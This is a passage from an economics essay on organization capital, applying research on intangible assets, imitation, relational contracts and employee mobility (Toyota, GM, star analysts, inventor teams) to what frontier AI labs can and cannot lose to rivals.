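where K is physical capital, O is organization capital and e^ε is the efficiency with which this particular firm uses it. The key staff can leave for a new firm and take O with them. They can't take e^ε, which depends on how well they and the old firm suit each other, but at the new firm they get the efficiency of the newest organizations, eˣ. They leave when

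e^ε / eˣ ≤ 1 − σ / √(2r)

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much x varies from year to year. If r is 8 percent and σ is 10 percent, they leave once the old firm's efficiency has fallen to 75 percent of a new firm's. They don't leave at 99 percent because they can move only once in this version, and it pays to wait in case new firms improve further. Until then, shareholders have to match what the staff could get by leaving, so the threat is valuable to the staff even if nobody goes.

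Companies seem to worry about losing key staff. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou read the annual reports of 50 firms with a lot of organization capital for their industry and 50 with little. Of the first group, 48 percent listed the loss of key staff as a risk, compared with 20 percent of the second. This is evidence that firms depend on certain people, but it doesn't show that those people could rebuild the firm's know-how elsewhere, which a later section examines. The model assumes that the old firm loses its organization capital when key staff leave.

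### Measuring it

Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), count any spending as investment if it reduces consumption now to increase it later. Training staff or reorganising a department can therefore count as investment, just as buying a machine does. They sort intangible capital into computerized information (such as software), innovative property (such as research results) and economic competencies (such as brands and organizational know-how). They had earlier estimated that American businesses invested about $1 trillion in intangibles in 1999, roughly as much as in tangible capital.

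Organization capital belongs to the third group. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, in *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital*, equate it with the firm-specific part of economic competencies, the largest category, at about 30 percent of American intangible assets. A firm can buy some of it from management consultants, as BBVA OpenMind explains, and its own managers produce the rest. In an AI lab, the training code would count as computerized information, new algorithms as innovative property, and the staff's ways of working together as economic competencies. Organization capital is not entirely distinct from secrets, however. Corrado and colleagues write that organizational competencies are valuable partly because a firm can keep competitors away from key information and technology.

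Since nobody can observe the stock of organization capital directly, economists add it up from yearly spending with the perpetual-inventory formula:

O(t) = (1 − δ) · O(t−1) + I(t)

Here O(t) is the stock at the end of year t, δ is the share that goes out of date or disappears each year, and I(t) is new investment. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou measure I(t) as a firm's selling, general and administrative expenses, adjusted for inflation. These are costs that accountants can't tie to a particular unit of output, including many white-collar wages, training, consulting and information technology. They set δ at 15 percent, the rate the US Bureau of Economic Analysis had used for research and development. They calculate the starting stock by dividing the first year's spending by g + δ, where g is the average growth rate of such spending, 10 percent.

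A firm that spends $100 million in its first year therefore starts with 100/0.25 = $400 million and ends the year with 0.85 × 400 + 100 = $440 million. The starting figure would be $500 million if δ were 10 percent and $167 million if it were 50 percent. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's results hold across that range, probably because they only rank each firm against others in its industry. The ranking may be reliable even though the dollar amount is not. In *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital* they count 30 percent of the spending as investment, which would reduce the $440 million to $132 million.

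The measure reflects real differences between firms. Firms that rank high on it are more productive than firms that rank low, and they spend more on information technology (2.1 percent of their assets, compared with 1.17 percent). They also tend to score higher in Bloom and Van Reenen's management survey, although that link is borderline statistically significant.

But the measure counts a bloated head office as investment in know-how. It also leaves out anything people learn on the job without extra spending, so two firms that spend the same amount have the same measured stock even if one learns far more. If a quarrel broke up a firm's best team, the formula would still carry over 85 percent of last year's stock. The measure would be particularly poor for an AI lab, which learns much of what it knows from experiments and may record their cost as research.

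Share prices are not a good alternative. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimate that share prices leave out about half of a firm's total value on average, because that half effectively belongs to key staff who could leave. The estimate depends on their model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies well to AI labs, whose researchers can often choose between several employers.

### Three tests

There is no reliable way to measure a lab's organizational capital as a whole, so it is more practical to ask three questions about each particular thing the lab has. Can someone write it down? Can one person carry it away, in memory or on a disk? Does it work on its own in another firm that has chips and competent engineers but none of the original lab's staff or internal systems?

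| | Can someone write it down? | Can one person carry it? | Does it work alone in another firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete secret | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Individual skill | In part | Yes | Mostly |
| Physical asset, such as a data centre | No, a description is no substitute | No | Yes |
| Organizational capital | In part | No | No |

The most informative question is whether something works on its own at another firm, because organizational capital is the only kind that clearly doesn't. The other two questions help to tell the remaining kinds apart. For example, a new employer can use a good programmer's skill at once but can't get it from a document.

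The answers are matters of degree, especially on whether knowledge can be written down. Nelson and Winter point out that algebra is easier to teach in words than carpentry, and carpentry easier than gymnastics. A student can spend a few minutes memorising a paragraph on how to land an aeroplane and still be unable to land one. Yet in a few emergencies, someone on the radio has talked an untrained person through a landing. People can put more of their knowledge into words when a lot depends on it, and a rival that had just hired an engineer from a leading lab would have strong reason to ask for a full explanation.

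A written instruction can also leave out the know-how behind it, as Nordstrom's advice to its sales staff did. Gibbons and Henderson explain that such instructions rely on a relational contract, an informal understanding between staff and managers that no court could enforce. So the test should be whether a competent reader could do the job from the text alone.

### Six cases from an AI lab

The table applies the tests to six things a frontier lab might have. The answers are judgements about a typical lab, and some would differ between labs.

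| | Can someone write it down? | Can one person carry it? | Does it work alone in another firm? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter trick | Yes, in a line or two | Yes | Usually | Discrete secret |
| Finished model weights | Yes, as a very large file | Yes, if security fails | Yes, with enough chips | A product that is easy to copy |
| Evaluation suite | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it goes out of date | A secret with a short life |
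| Log of failed experiments | Yes, at length | Yes | In part | Mixed |
| Training codebase | Yes, but not all the reasons behind it | The files, yes | Only after adaptation | Mixed |
| Habit of reporting bad results early | Only as an instruction | No | No | Organizational capital |

A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training, such as how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. A trick might be a rule for making those steps smaller as the model gets larger. The rule fits on one line, and a rival could test it on small models with little compute. Aschenbrenner had this sort of secret in mind when he wrote about what could pass in an hour's conversation. But the best setting may depend on the lab's own data and model design, so a rule for finding the setting is more useful to a rival than the setting itself.

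Model weights are a model's parameter values at the end of training. They are much too long to be a discrete secret, but whoever obtains them, and has the chips and software to run them, gets nearly all of that model's capability. In this respect they are more like a machine than know-how, except that copying them costs almost nothing. A lab's organizational capital produces the weights, but they contain little of it. A thief could use the model and train it further, but would not learn from the file how the lab had chosen its data or kept the training run stable. Stealing the weights could therefore close the gap in current capability but leave the thief well behind in making the next model.

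An evaluation suite is a lab's own collection of benchmarks. A rival that copied one could use it almost immediately to judge its own experiments. The tasks become less useful once models solve nearly all of them, or once the answers get into the training data. The rival would then need people who can write new tasks and can tell when a high score reflects a flaw in the scoring program. That ability is individual skill if it belongs to one gifted researcher, but organizational capital if it depends on engineers, subject experts and the people who train the models regularly checking each other's work.

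The log of failed experiments is harder to classify. Each entry is a small secret, and together they could save a rival a lot of compute, since most of a lab's compute goes to experiments. But the entries need interpretation. "No improvement" could mean that the idea was bad, that the code had a bug or that the model was too small for the idea to help. Levitt and March describe routines as preserving the lessons of experience without the history, whereas a log preserves the history and leaves readers to work out the lessons. Someone who took part in the experiments can often interpret the entries, so the log and one well-chosen recruit may be worth more together than separately.

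The training codebase is already in writing, and Corrado and colleagues would count it as software. A stolen copy would still be hard to use. It probably relies on the lab's own systems for storing data and scheduling work, and engineers may have tuned it for one type of chip. Some strange-looking lines prevent failures that only the people who saw them remember. QuantEcon lists familiarity with a firm's computer system and knowing whom to ask among the things that are costly to transfer between firms. A lab that documents its code carefully so that new employees can start work quickly also makes the code more useful to a thief. A codebase would therefore be closer to a secret in a well-documented lab than in an untidy one.

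The habit of reporting bad results early is a clear example of organizational capital. Suppose a researcher finds that a promising method has stopped working at larger scale. She tells the team that day, and her manager cancels the next experiment to save compute. The rule can be written in one sentence, but she follows it because she expects that bad news won't damage her career, and her manager relies on her because others have been equally frank before. If she moves to a lab that punishes failure, she will probably stop reporting bad results early. A respected manager who moved there with several colleagues might establish the habit, though the existing staff would need time to believe that they wouldn't be punished for bad news.

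This habit is also the hardest of the six to value. No one has measured how much compute it saves, and a lab could have excellent working relationships and still pursue the wrong methods. The habit does affect the other assets, because a log of failed experiments is complete only if people admit their failures. A rival that stole the log would benefit from the habit up to the day of the theft, but would have to discover later failures itself.

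## Why rivals fail to copy what they can see

Writers have published more than 300 books and thousands of articles about Toyota, yet other car companies struggled for years to match its factories. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, use Toyota's case to narrow down why good practices spread slowly. Managers may not know they are behind, may not understand what the leader does differently, or may understand it but have little reason to act because competition is weak. But some companies admit they are behind, have read the books, spend heavily to catch up and still can't get their organisations to change. A trailing AI lab surely knows it is behind and wants to close the gap, so the reasons for this last kind of failure matter most here.

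### Not knowing what made the difference

Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which practices cause a firm's success, even inside the firm. Reed and DeFillippi's *Causal ambiguity* traces the idea to Lippman and Rumelt's *Uncertain Imitability* (1982), which described a "basic ambiguity concerning the nature of the causal connections between actions and results". As in Syverson's model of entry, a firm pays to enter an industry before it knows how efficient it will be. Lippman and Rumelt add that it can't improve its chances by studying the winners. Each entrant's costs are an independent random draw, according to a summary by Peter Zemsky reproduced in Klein's *Why Do Firms Differ?* (2012).

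Suppose entry costs $10 million. One entrant in five turns out to be efficient and earns $50 million, while the other four earn nothing and leave. The average entrant earns $10 million, which just covers the cost, so nobody else has a reason to enter. The survivors still earn five times what they invested, and competition doesn't reduce their profits. This can happen without economies of scale or market power.

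An AI lab faces a version of this problem whenever it changes several things at once. If it makes ten changes between two models, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and it can test only a few at full scale. Labs reduce the ambiguity with ablations, in which they retrain a small model with one change removed and compare the results. Ten such runs show what each change contributes when the other nine are in place, but not whether the same holds for a much larger model. The methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied differed greatly in how well they worked at different scales.

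*Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* models a rival that learns by observing the leader, and concludes that this kind of ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting advantage based on capability. Ambiguity can also hurt the leader, which may drop a practice without realising that its success depended on it. AI labs probably suffer less from ambiguity than most firms because they can run so many controlled experiments on their models, although they can't run comparable experiments on how they organise their staff.

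### Choices that depend on each other

A rival may know every practice the leader uses and still fail because the practices work only in combination. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, analysed this as complementarity, the case where one practice is worth more when certain others are in place. If y(a, b) is a factory's output, and a and b are 1 when it uses a practice and 0 when it does not, the two practices are complements when

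y(1,1) − y(0,1) > y(1,0) − y(0,0)

A hypothetical factory makes 100 units a day. If it only switches to flexible machines, it makes 95, because they are slower. If it only shortens its production runs, it makes 90, because workers spend more time resetting the old machines. If it does both, it makes 120. Flexible machines therefore reduce output by 5 units on their own but increase it by 30 when production runs are short. A manager who tries one change at a time will reject both, because each lowers output on its own.

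*Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) compares two car plants in 1986. Toyota's Takaoka plant kept enough parts for two hours of production, while the General Motors (GM) plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, kept enough for two weeks. Low stocks save money and space, but one bad batch of parts can stop the line. Toyota could take that risk partly because parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as American ones. If GM had cut its stocks before getting more reliable parts, its line would probably have stopped more often.

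Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, built a model to test whether complexity alone could protect a leader. He left out the usual barriers to imitation and varied only the number of choices in a strategy and how strongly they interact. Complexity undermines each of the three ways a rival in the model could catch up. The rival could calculate the best strategy, but 30 yes-or-no choices produce about 1.07 billion combinations, and Rivkin proved that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general method. It could improve its own strategy one step at a time, but it would soon get stuck, like the manager who rejects both changes. Or it could copy the leader's whole strategy, but then small errors would make it perform much worse.

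Small copying errors do more damage when a firm's choices depend on each other. Suppose that a rival copies each of 30 choices correctly 95 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent. If each choice contributes separately, the rival gets 95 percent of the benefit on average. If the benefit appears only when all 30 are right, the rival has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, chance of getting it and otherwise gets nothing.

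| Number of linked choices | 90% accuracy per choice | 95% accuracy per choice | 99% accuracy per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

Few real strategies are all-or-nothing. If the 30 choices form six separate groups of five, and each group works only when all five choices are right, the average copy delivers 77 percent of the benefit. A lab that keeps its data processing, training code and evaluation separate, so that its teams can work independently, may therefore be easier to copy piece by piece.

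A rival can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 21 percent chance of success, the rival would have a 52 percent chance of succeeding within three attempts. If each attempt needs a three-month training run, as in Ho's example, three attempts take nine months. In practice, the second attempt would probably repeat some errors from the first, because the same misunderstanding causes them.

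Complexity can also make it harder for the leader to repeat its own success. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) found that the leader and its rivals can all reproduce a simple strategy easily, and all struggle with a very intricate one. The leader's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, where it can reproduce its strategy in a new setting more easily than a rival can imitate it. For an AI lab, the new setting might be its next model or a second research site.

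Sometimes a rival is right not to copy. *When mimicry leads to divergence* examined professional video-game teams, whose strategies and coordination are observable. Teams were less likely to imitate a competitor when the way their members' choices depended on each other differed from the competitor's. Good communication or shared experience helped teams imitate despite this difference.

### Why spending more does not save enough time

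In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) tell a joke about an American visitor who asks a British lord how to grow a lawn like his. The lord recommends good soil, good seed, daily watering and weekly mowing, kept up for five centuries. Dierickx and Cool use the joke to argue that some assets take a firm years of consistent effort to build, and that hurrying is wasteful. They compare know-how to water in a bathtub, where a firm can turn the tap at once but the level takes time to rise. They write that earlier empirical studies suggest a firm gains less know-how by doubling its research spending for half the time than by spending at the original rate for the full time.

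Suppose that a lab gains know-how each year equal to the square root of its spending that year. The leader spent 1 unit a year for four years and gained 4 units of know-how. A rival that spends 2 units a year gains only 1.41 units of know-how a year, so it needs 2.8 years to catch up. To catch up in two years, it would have to spend 4 units a year, or 8 in total, twice what the leader spent. The square root is only an illustration, and the extra spending needed to catch up faster could be larger or smaller.

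In AI research, the penalty arises because the result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next. More chips let a lab run many experiments at once, but some will turn out to have been pointless. Dierickx and Cool add that existing know-how makes it easier to gain more, and that one asset can depend on another. A manufacturer without a large service network, for example, hears fewer of the customer suggestions that lead to new products.

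A follower has an important advantage over the leader because it needn't repeat the leader's mistakes. If half of the leader's work went into ideas that failed, and the follower knows which ones to avoid, it needs only 2 units of know-how. At double the leader's spending, it would catch up in 1.4 years. The follower may also find a way around the leader's asset. Xerox had an extensive service network for its photocopiers, and Canon competed by designing copiers that needed less service.

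### Promises that no court could enforce

Gibbons and Henderson think that many valuable practices depend on relational contracts, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what people should do. Toyota asks assembly workers to pull a rope, the andon cord, when they see a problem. A supervisor comes to help, and if they can't solve it, the whole line may stop. Any car company can install a rope, but workers must also judge which problems are worth a stoppage, and supervisors must decide how to treat someone who pulled it by mistake. Workers who expect blame won't pull the cord, and those who want a rest may pull it too often. Workers who suggest improvements also have to trust that the company won't use their suggestions to cut their jobs.

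Such an arrangement needs credibility, which means that people believe each other's promises. Gibbons and Henderson explain it with a repeated game. In each period, a person gets C by keeping a promise. Breaking it gives a larger amount, D, once, but from then on the other side stops cooperating and the person gets only P. The person keeps the promise if

C + C/r > D + P/r, or r < (C − P)/(D − C)

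where r is the rate at which the person discounts the future. It is higher if the relationship may end soon.

The research manager from earlier relies on staff to report bad results. In invented units, their honesty is worth 10 to her each quarter. By blaming a researcher for an expensive failure, she could gain 30 once, but her staff would then hide their problems and she would get only 4 a quarter. She keeps her promise as long as r is below (10 − 4)/(30 − 10), or 30 percent. If her ordinary discount rate is 2 percent a quarter and the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending each quarter, r is about 13 percent and she keeps her promise. If that chance is 25 percent, r is 36 percent and she is better off breaking it. Rapid staff turnover can therefore damage a lab's working relationships even among people who haven't left.

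The arrangement also needs clarity, meaning that people understand the promise. A firm could in principle gain credibility at once, but Gibbons and Henderson argue that clarity takes time. Besides how to do the job, an employee must learn what her manager could do to help or harm her, what the manager would gain from each choice, and what she stands to gain if both cooperate. While everyone cooperates, nobody sees what would happen if someone didn't, so new employees have to guess. In a model by Ellison and Holden (2009), which Gibbons and Henderson describe, people cannot discuss some situations until they have been through them together.

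Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, had to clarify its promise of a fair bonus after decades of success. It paid its Cleveland workers for each piece they made, plus a bonus that on average roughly matched their piecework pay. Managers set the bonus by judging qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Then the company lost so much money expanding abroad that it made an overall loss, although Cleveland was earning record profits. Nobody had ever needed to ask whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln decided on Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay the bonus.

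A similar misunderstanding ended badly at the investment bank CS First Boston. Its bankers thought their bonuses should match those at other leading banks, while its Swiss owner, Credit Suisse, thought bonuses should depend on performance. For two years the whole industry did poorly, so both rules led to the same bonuses. In the third year, CS First Boston improved but did worse than its competitors. Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but not to the level that competitors paid. Although each side could believe it had kept its word, many prominent bankers left.

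People may also stop learning about each other before they have found the best way to work together. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Chassang (2010) in which a manager doesn't know which of an employee's possible actions are productive, and even productive actions sometimes fail. When the employee tries something new, the manager can't tell bad luck from laziness, so she has to punish some honest failures to discourage it. Once the pair has found a few actions that work, finding more may not be worth the further punishment. Two identical pairs of managers and employees can therefore settle permanently at different levels of productivity, depending on their early luck.

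Merck, the drug company, is the closest of Gibbons and Henderson's cases to an AI lab. From the 1980s, advances in biology let drug companies look for drugs that acted on a known mechanism of disease instead of relying on large-scale trial and error. Their researchers had to contribute to the new science to follow it, so Merck asked its scientists to behave almost like academics while still helping to discover drugs. Managers had no formula for how many papers a scientist should publish or when a conference was a waste of time. Companies that based scientists' careers partly on their outside reputation produced more patents, even after accounting for differences between firms and fields of medicine. The approach still spread slowly, although most of the industry agreed that it worked.

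These cases make the argument plausible but don't prove it. Gibbons and Henderson chose Lincoln, Toyota and Merck because those firms were successful, and they call their account a hypothesis that needs careful testing.

### Field evidence from a trucking company

Blader, Gartenberg and colleagues (2015), in *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts*, tested part of the hypothesis at a large American trucking company that was introducing a Toyota-inspired style of management site by site. In the first phase, the company told employees about teamwork, shared responsibility and giving more authority to front-line workers, but did not change pay or formal procedures. Any effect should therefore have come from a change in working relationships.

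The study covered 3,179 drivers at 73 sites. Drivers at sites that had begun the programme wasted less fuel and idled their engines less. They also came about 0.2 percentage points closer to the best fuel economy that the truck's computer calculated was possible, although this difference was only marginally significant. Drivers at these sites also felt more engaged with their work. Adjusting for engagement shrank the differences between the sites, and two of the three were no longer statistically significant. The company chose the order in which sites began the programme to reduce travel for its regional managers, so the order was close to random, but the study was not a true experiment.

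The effects were larger when the company added a formal practice. *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices* (Blader, Gartenberg and Prat, 2015) describes an experiment in which the company publicly ranked drivers by performance at randomly chosen sites. Compared with sites that had no public rankings, fuel efficiency rose by 4.5 percent where the teamwork programme had not begun and fell by 10.7 percent where it had. The rankings had no effect when they identified drivers by number instead of name, which suggests that competition between colleagues caused both results.

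The same practice therefore helped some parts of the company and harmed others, although their formal rules and pay were identical. A competitor that visited a site where the rankings worked could copy them exactly and end up worse off. To avoid this, it would need to know how the drivers regarded each other and the company, which it would not find in any manual.

### What General Motors learned from Toyota

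GM had an unusually good opportunity to copy a rival. In 1984 it opened a factory with Toyota in Fremont, California, called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), to learn Toyota's methods. The building was a GM plant that had closed two years earlier. It had been one of GM's least productive, with unexcused absence often above 20 percent and a backlog of more than 1,000 formal complaints from workers. As Helper and Henderson recount, Toyota agreed to rehire the entire union leadership, and 99 percent of NUMMI's assembly workers had worked at the old plant for GM. NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's factories in Japan.

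So the workers and their union had not been the main obstacle, and the methods did not depend on Japanese culture. But Toyota already had the know-how and transferred it directly, which is easier than imitation in Rivkin's model. GM then had to transfer it from Fremont to dozens of other plants that Toyota did not run.

*Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) describes how GM at first installed individual tools such as andon cords in its own plants, where they failed because the plants lacked the teams that made them useful. The first advisers who returned from NUMMI moved from place to place without much effect. Their colleagues did not share their vocabulary or agree that GM needed what they had learned. A GM manager could watch workers pull the cord at Fremont every day, but that did not give workers in another plant a reason to trust their supervisor.

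GM had plenty of money to invest but still lagged behind Toyota. Between 1980 and 1985, it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda at the time. Yet in 1986, its Framingham plant took 31 hours to do a standard set of assembly work that took 16 hours at Toyota's Takaoka plant. Suppliers that sold to both Toyota and American carmakers also improved more for Toyota. Between 1990 and 1996, the average one cut defects by 50 percent for Toyota but by only 26 percent for its largest American customer. These suppliers had the necessary skills, so part of Toyota's advantage probably lay in its relationships with them.

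GM did eventually learn. Jack Smith, who had led its negotiations with Toyota, became chief executive in 1992, and GM set up a more organised system for sharing what it had learned. It also used Toyota's methods in newly built factories, which had no old habits to change. *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) concludes that GM's quality and productivity improved significantly relative to its main rivals and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key reason. Inkpen's 2008 study adds that systematic methods of transfer can overcome causal ambiguity. *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* also attributes American carmakers' recovery in the early 1990s partly to what they had learned from Japan, although exchange rates helped and the figures included cars that Japanese companies made in the United States.

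GM learned slowly, however. Chevrolet, its largest brand, did not begin to approach Toyota and Honda in quality rankings until 2012, 28 years after NUMMI opened. The difficulty of copying explains only part of this delay. Helper and Henderson argue that GM's senior managers denied or misunderstood the Japanese threat for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and that the problem of building new working relationships came mainly in the 1990s, after GM had decided to change. An AI lab that already takes its rivals seriously would not lose those early years.

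Transfers between parts of one company are often difficult, even without a foreign partner. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, surveyed 122 transfers of good practices within eight companies. The main obstacles were causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why a practice worked), a poor relationship between the two units, and a receiving unit that knew too little to use the practice. Managers often blame a lack of motivation instead. The obstacles Szulanski found could also explain why productivity continued to differ so much across the food company's 41 units.

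### What leaks and what does not

Other evidence suggests that industrial knowledge spreads quickly. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed 100 American firms. Rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. They learned from departing employees, suppliers, customers, conferences and informal conversations between engineers, and by taking products apart. On these figures, a lead based on one technical idea would not last long.

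But rivals that have the information can't always use it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products and found that imitating one took on average about 70 percent as long as the original innovation and cost about 65 percent as much. Imitators saved some time and money, but less than we would expect if information were all they needed.

Economists have also found large spillovers (the benefits that one firm's research brings to others). In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that research spending by American companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. Firms gained from research by others that worked on similar technologies. This is strong evidence against the idea that know-how stays where someone develops it, but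 it concerns research and development and provides little evidence on whether firms acquire each other's management or working relationships. A firm may also need its own researchers to benefit, as the drug companies did.

The evidence that knowledge leaks and the evidence that imitation fails mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. A rival can quickly learn that something is possible, what a product does and how an individual technique works. In AI, other labs learned from the release of o1 that training models to reason was worth the effort. Anyone could have described an andon cord after one visit to a Toyota plant.

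Knowledge of how to combine techniques spreads more slowly, because a rival has to adapt them to its own systems and find its own errors. AI labs may do this much faster than carmakers, because they can test a change to a model in days or weeks, and the behavior of code, unlike that of workers, doesn't depend on trust in a manager. Working relationships are the least likely to spread to rivals, because each rival has to build them with its own staff, who remember how it treated them before.

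## Whether know-how leaves with the people

A company that can't copy a rival's know-how can try to hire the people who use it. If it lies in individuals, each recruit brings a share of it. If it lies in teams, recruits bring it only when they move together, and if it lies in the firm's systems and routines, most of it stays behind. Economists and management researchers have looked for all three by measuring how people's work changes when they switch employers or lose a colleague.

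### Know-how that stays in the plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a large carmaker's assembly plant. Defects fell steeply in the first weeks of production, as people found and fixed problems in hundreds of processes along the line. A newly started shift inherited these gains, whereas it would have had to relearn them if the knowledge had stayed with the workers. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were important in producing the knowledge but did not retain most of it, which fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker who noticed badly fitting doors might prompt an engineer to adjust a tool, and the next shift would use that tool without knowing why it had been adjusted.

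A competitor that hired the whole first shift would therefore have gained much less than the plant had learned. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou assume the opposite in their model, where key staff take the organization capital with them. But the new shift worked in the same plant, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to move the know-how somewhere else. An AI lab's training code may work similarly, since a new engineer benefits from every fix that earlier engineers made. This kind of know-how is hard to hire away, but a thief could copy at least the part that is in files.

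### Skill that depends on the employer

Even an individual's skill may work better in one organisation than in another. Some heart surgeons operate at several hospitals during the same period, so researchers can compare the same person in different places. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, measured surgeons' performance by their patients' death rate. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. They had probably learned to work with a particular hospital's staff and equipment. But surgeons may also take more of their patients to the hospital where their results are better, which could explain part of the pattern.

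*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a breakthrough procedure came into use. Experience with that exact procedure improved their performance more than related experience did, but less of that benefit carried over to other hospitals. Similarly, what an engineer learns from spending two years keeping training runs stable on one lab's chips and software could be very useful there but harder to apply at another lab.

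Star financial analysts are closer to AI researchers in that rival firms compete for them with very high pay. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 of them at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. They counted analysts as stars if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the best analysts covering their industry, based on scores from professional investors. Analysts who change banks usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so the main change is the employer. Eighty-five percent of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

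Analysts' performance fell by about 20 percent on average after they moved to another bank, and had not returned to its old level five years later. It fell most when analysts left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. When analysts moved between similar banks, their performance fell for two years and then matched that of analysts who had stayed where they were. Analysts who moved up to one of the big six often had no decline, though they didn't improve either. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

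We would expect some decline anyway, because banks hire analysts at their peak and few people stay there. But this should affect all movers, and the decline depended on where they went and with whom. *Can They Take It With Them?*, also about star analysts who changed employers, found that those who moved alone had one of the steepest declines, while those who moved with colleagues had no significant decline in the short or long term. However, analysts were not assigned to these groups at random. A bank that hires a whole team may already have decided to spend heavily on the industry it covers, which would help the analyst even without the colleagues.

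Hiring a large group can also fail. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, its head of equities, Arthur Kirsch, picked 70 professionals and took them to County NatWest Securities. Most of the stars left in less than two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Prudential Securities hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months in 1987, and by 1988 it had fired a quarter of the stars. Both cases come from Groysberg and colleagues, who were arguing against hiring stars and may have chosen cases that suited them. Still, the cases suggest that good people hired from elsewhere do not necessarily form a working team, and that even people who know each other need a suitable organisation around them.

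Female stars are another exception. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, reports that they, unlike male stars, often continue to do well after changing employers. He attributes this to their relying less on networks inside the organisation, which men often dominate, and choosing new employers more carefully. How portable a person's skill is therefore depends partly on how they work.

### Know-how that belongs to a team

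The analysts who moved with colleagues may have kept something that belongs to the team rather than to any one person or the firm. This is hard to test because people usually stop working together for a reason, such as a failing project. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided most of this problem by studying inventors whose co-inventor had died. They linked American patents to tax records, identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. They compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched living inventors.

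The comparison is a difference in differences:

effect = (S_after − S_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where S is the average outcome for the survivors and C the average for the comparison group. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups, such as ageing or the fact that recent patents have had less time to collect citations. Eight years after the death, survivors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year at their average income. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15 percent.

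The loss seems to come from the broken collaboration. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption of the firm as the main cause by looking for a similar effect on people who had worked at the same firm as the dead inventor but had never invented anything with that person. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together closely. It was much smaller when the researchers left out the pair's joint patents, although the survivors' other work suffered too.

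The data also fit the idea that a partnership becomes more valuable with experience, but not the idea that some people are simply a good match from the start. A rival lab therefore can't replace a long-standing team just by finding people with compatible talents. It would also have to wait while they learned to work together.

But know-how that no one person could carry away may still leave the firm if a rival hires several members of the team. Among inventors who applied for a patent together in 2002, any other patent that one of them applied for between 1997 and 2007 had a 30.4 percent chance of including at least one other member of the 2002 team. The chance was still 21.6 percent when the other patent belonged to a different owner, usually a different employer. *Teams and Bankruptcy* reports that inventors who depended on their teams became somewhat less productive after a bankruptcy,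 but did better if they relocated together.

### Evidence that individuals matter most

Some of the largest studies of inventors point the other way. Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2017), in *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation*, used patents granted between 1973 and 2010 to ask whether inventors or their employers account for differences in inventive output. In simplified form, their model is

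yᵢₜ = θᵢ + ψⱼ + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the patenting of inventor i in year t, θᵢ is the inventor's own effect and ψⱼ is the effect of the firm j where the inventor works. Measured influences such as the firm's size and research spending are in xᵢₜ, and εᵢₜ is the remainder.

The model separates inventors' contributions from their firms' by using inventors who change employers. In the paper's example, inventor A produces two patents at firm X, and inventor C produces three at firm Y. Inventor B produces four at X, then six after moving to Y. The model attributes B's two extra patents to Y's advantage over X. Without that advantage, C would have produced only one patent, so A is the better inventor despite having fewer patents.

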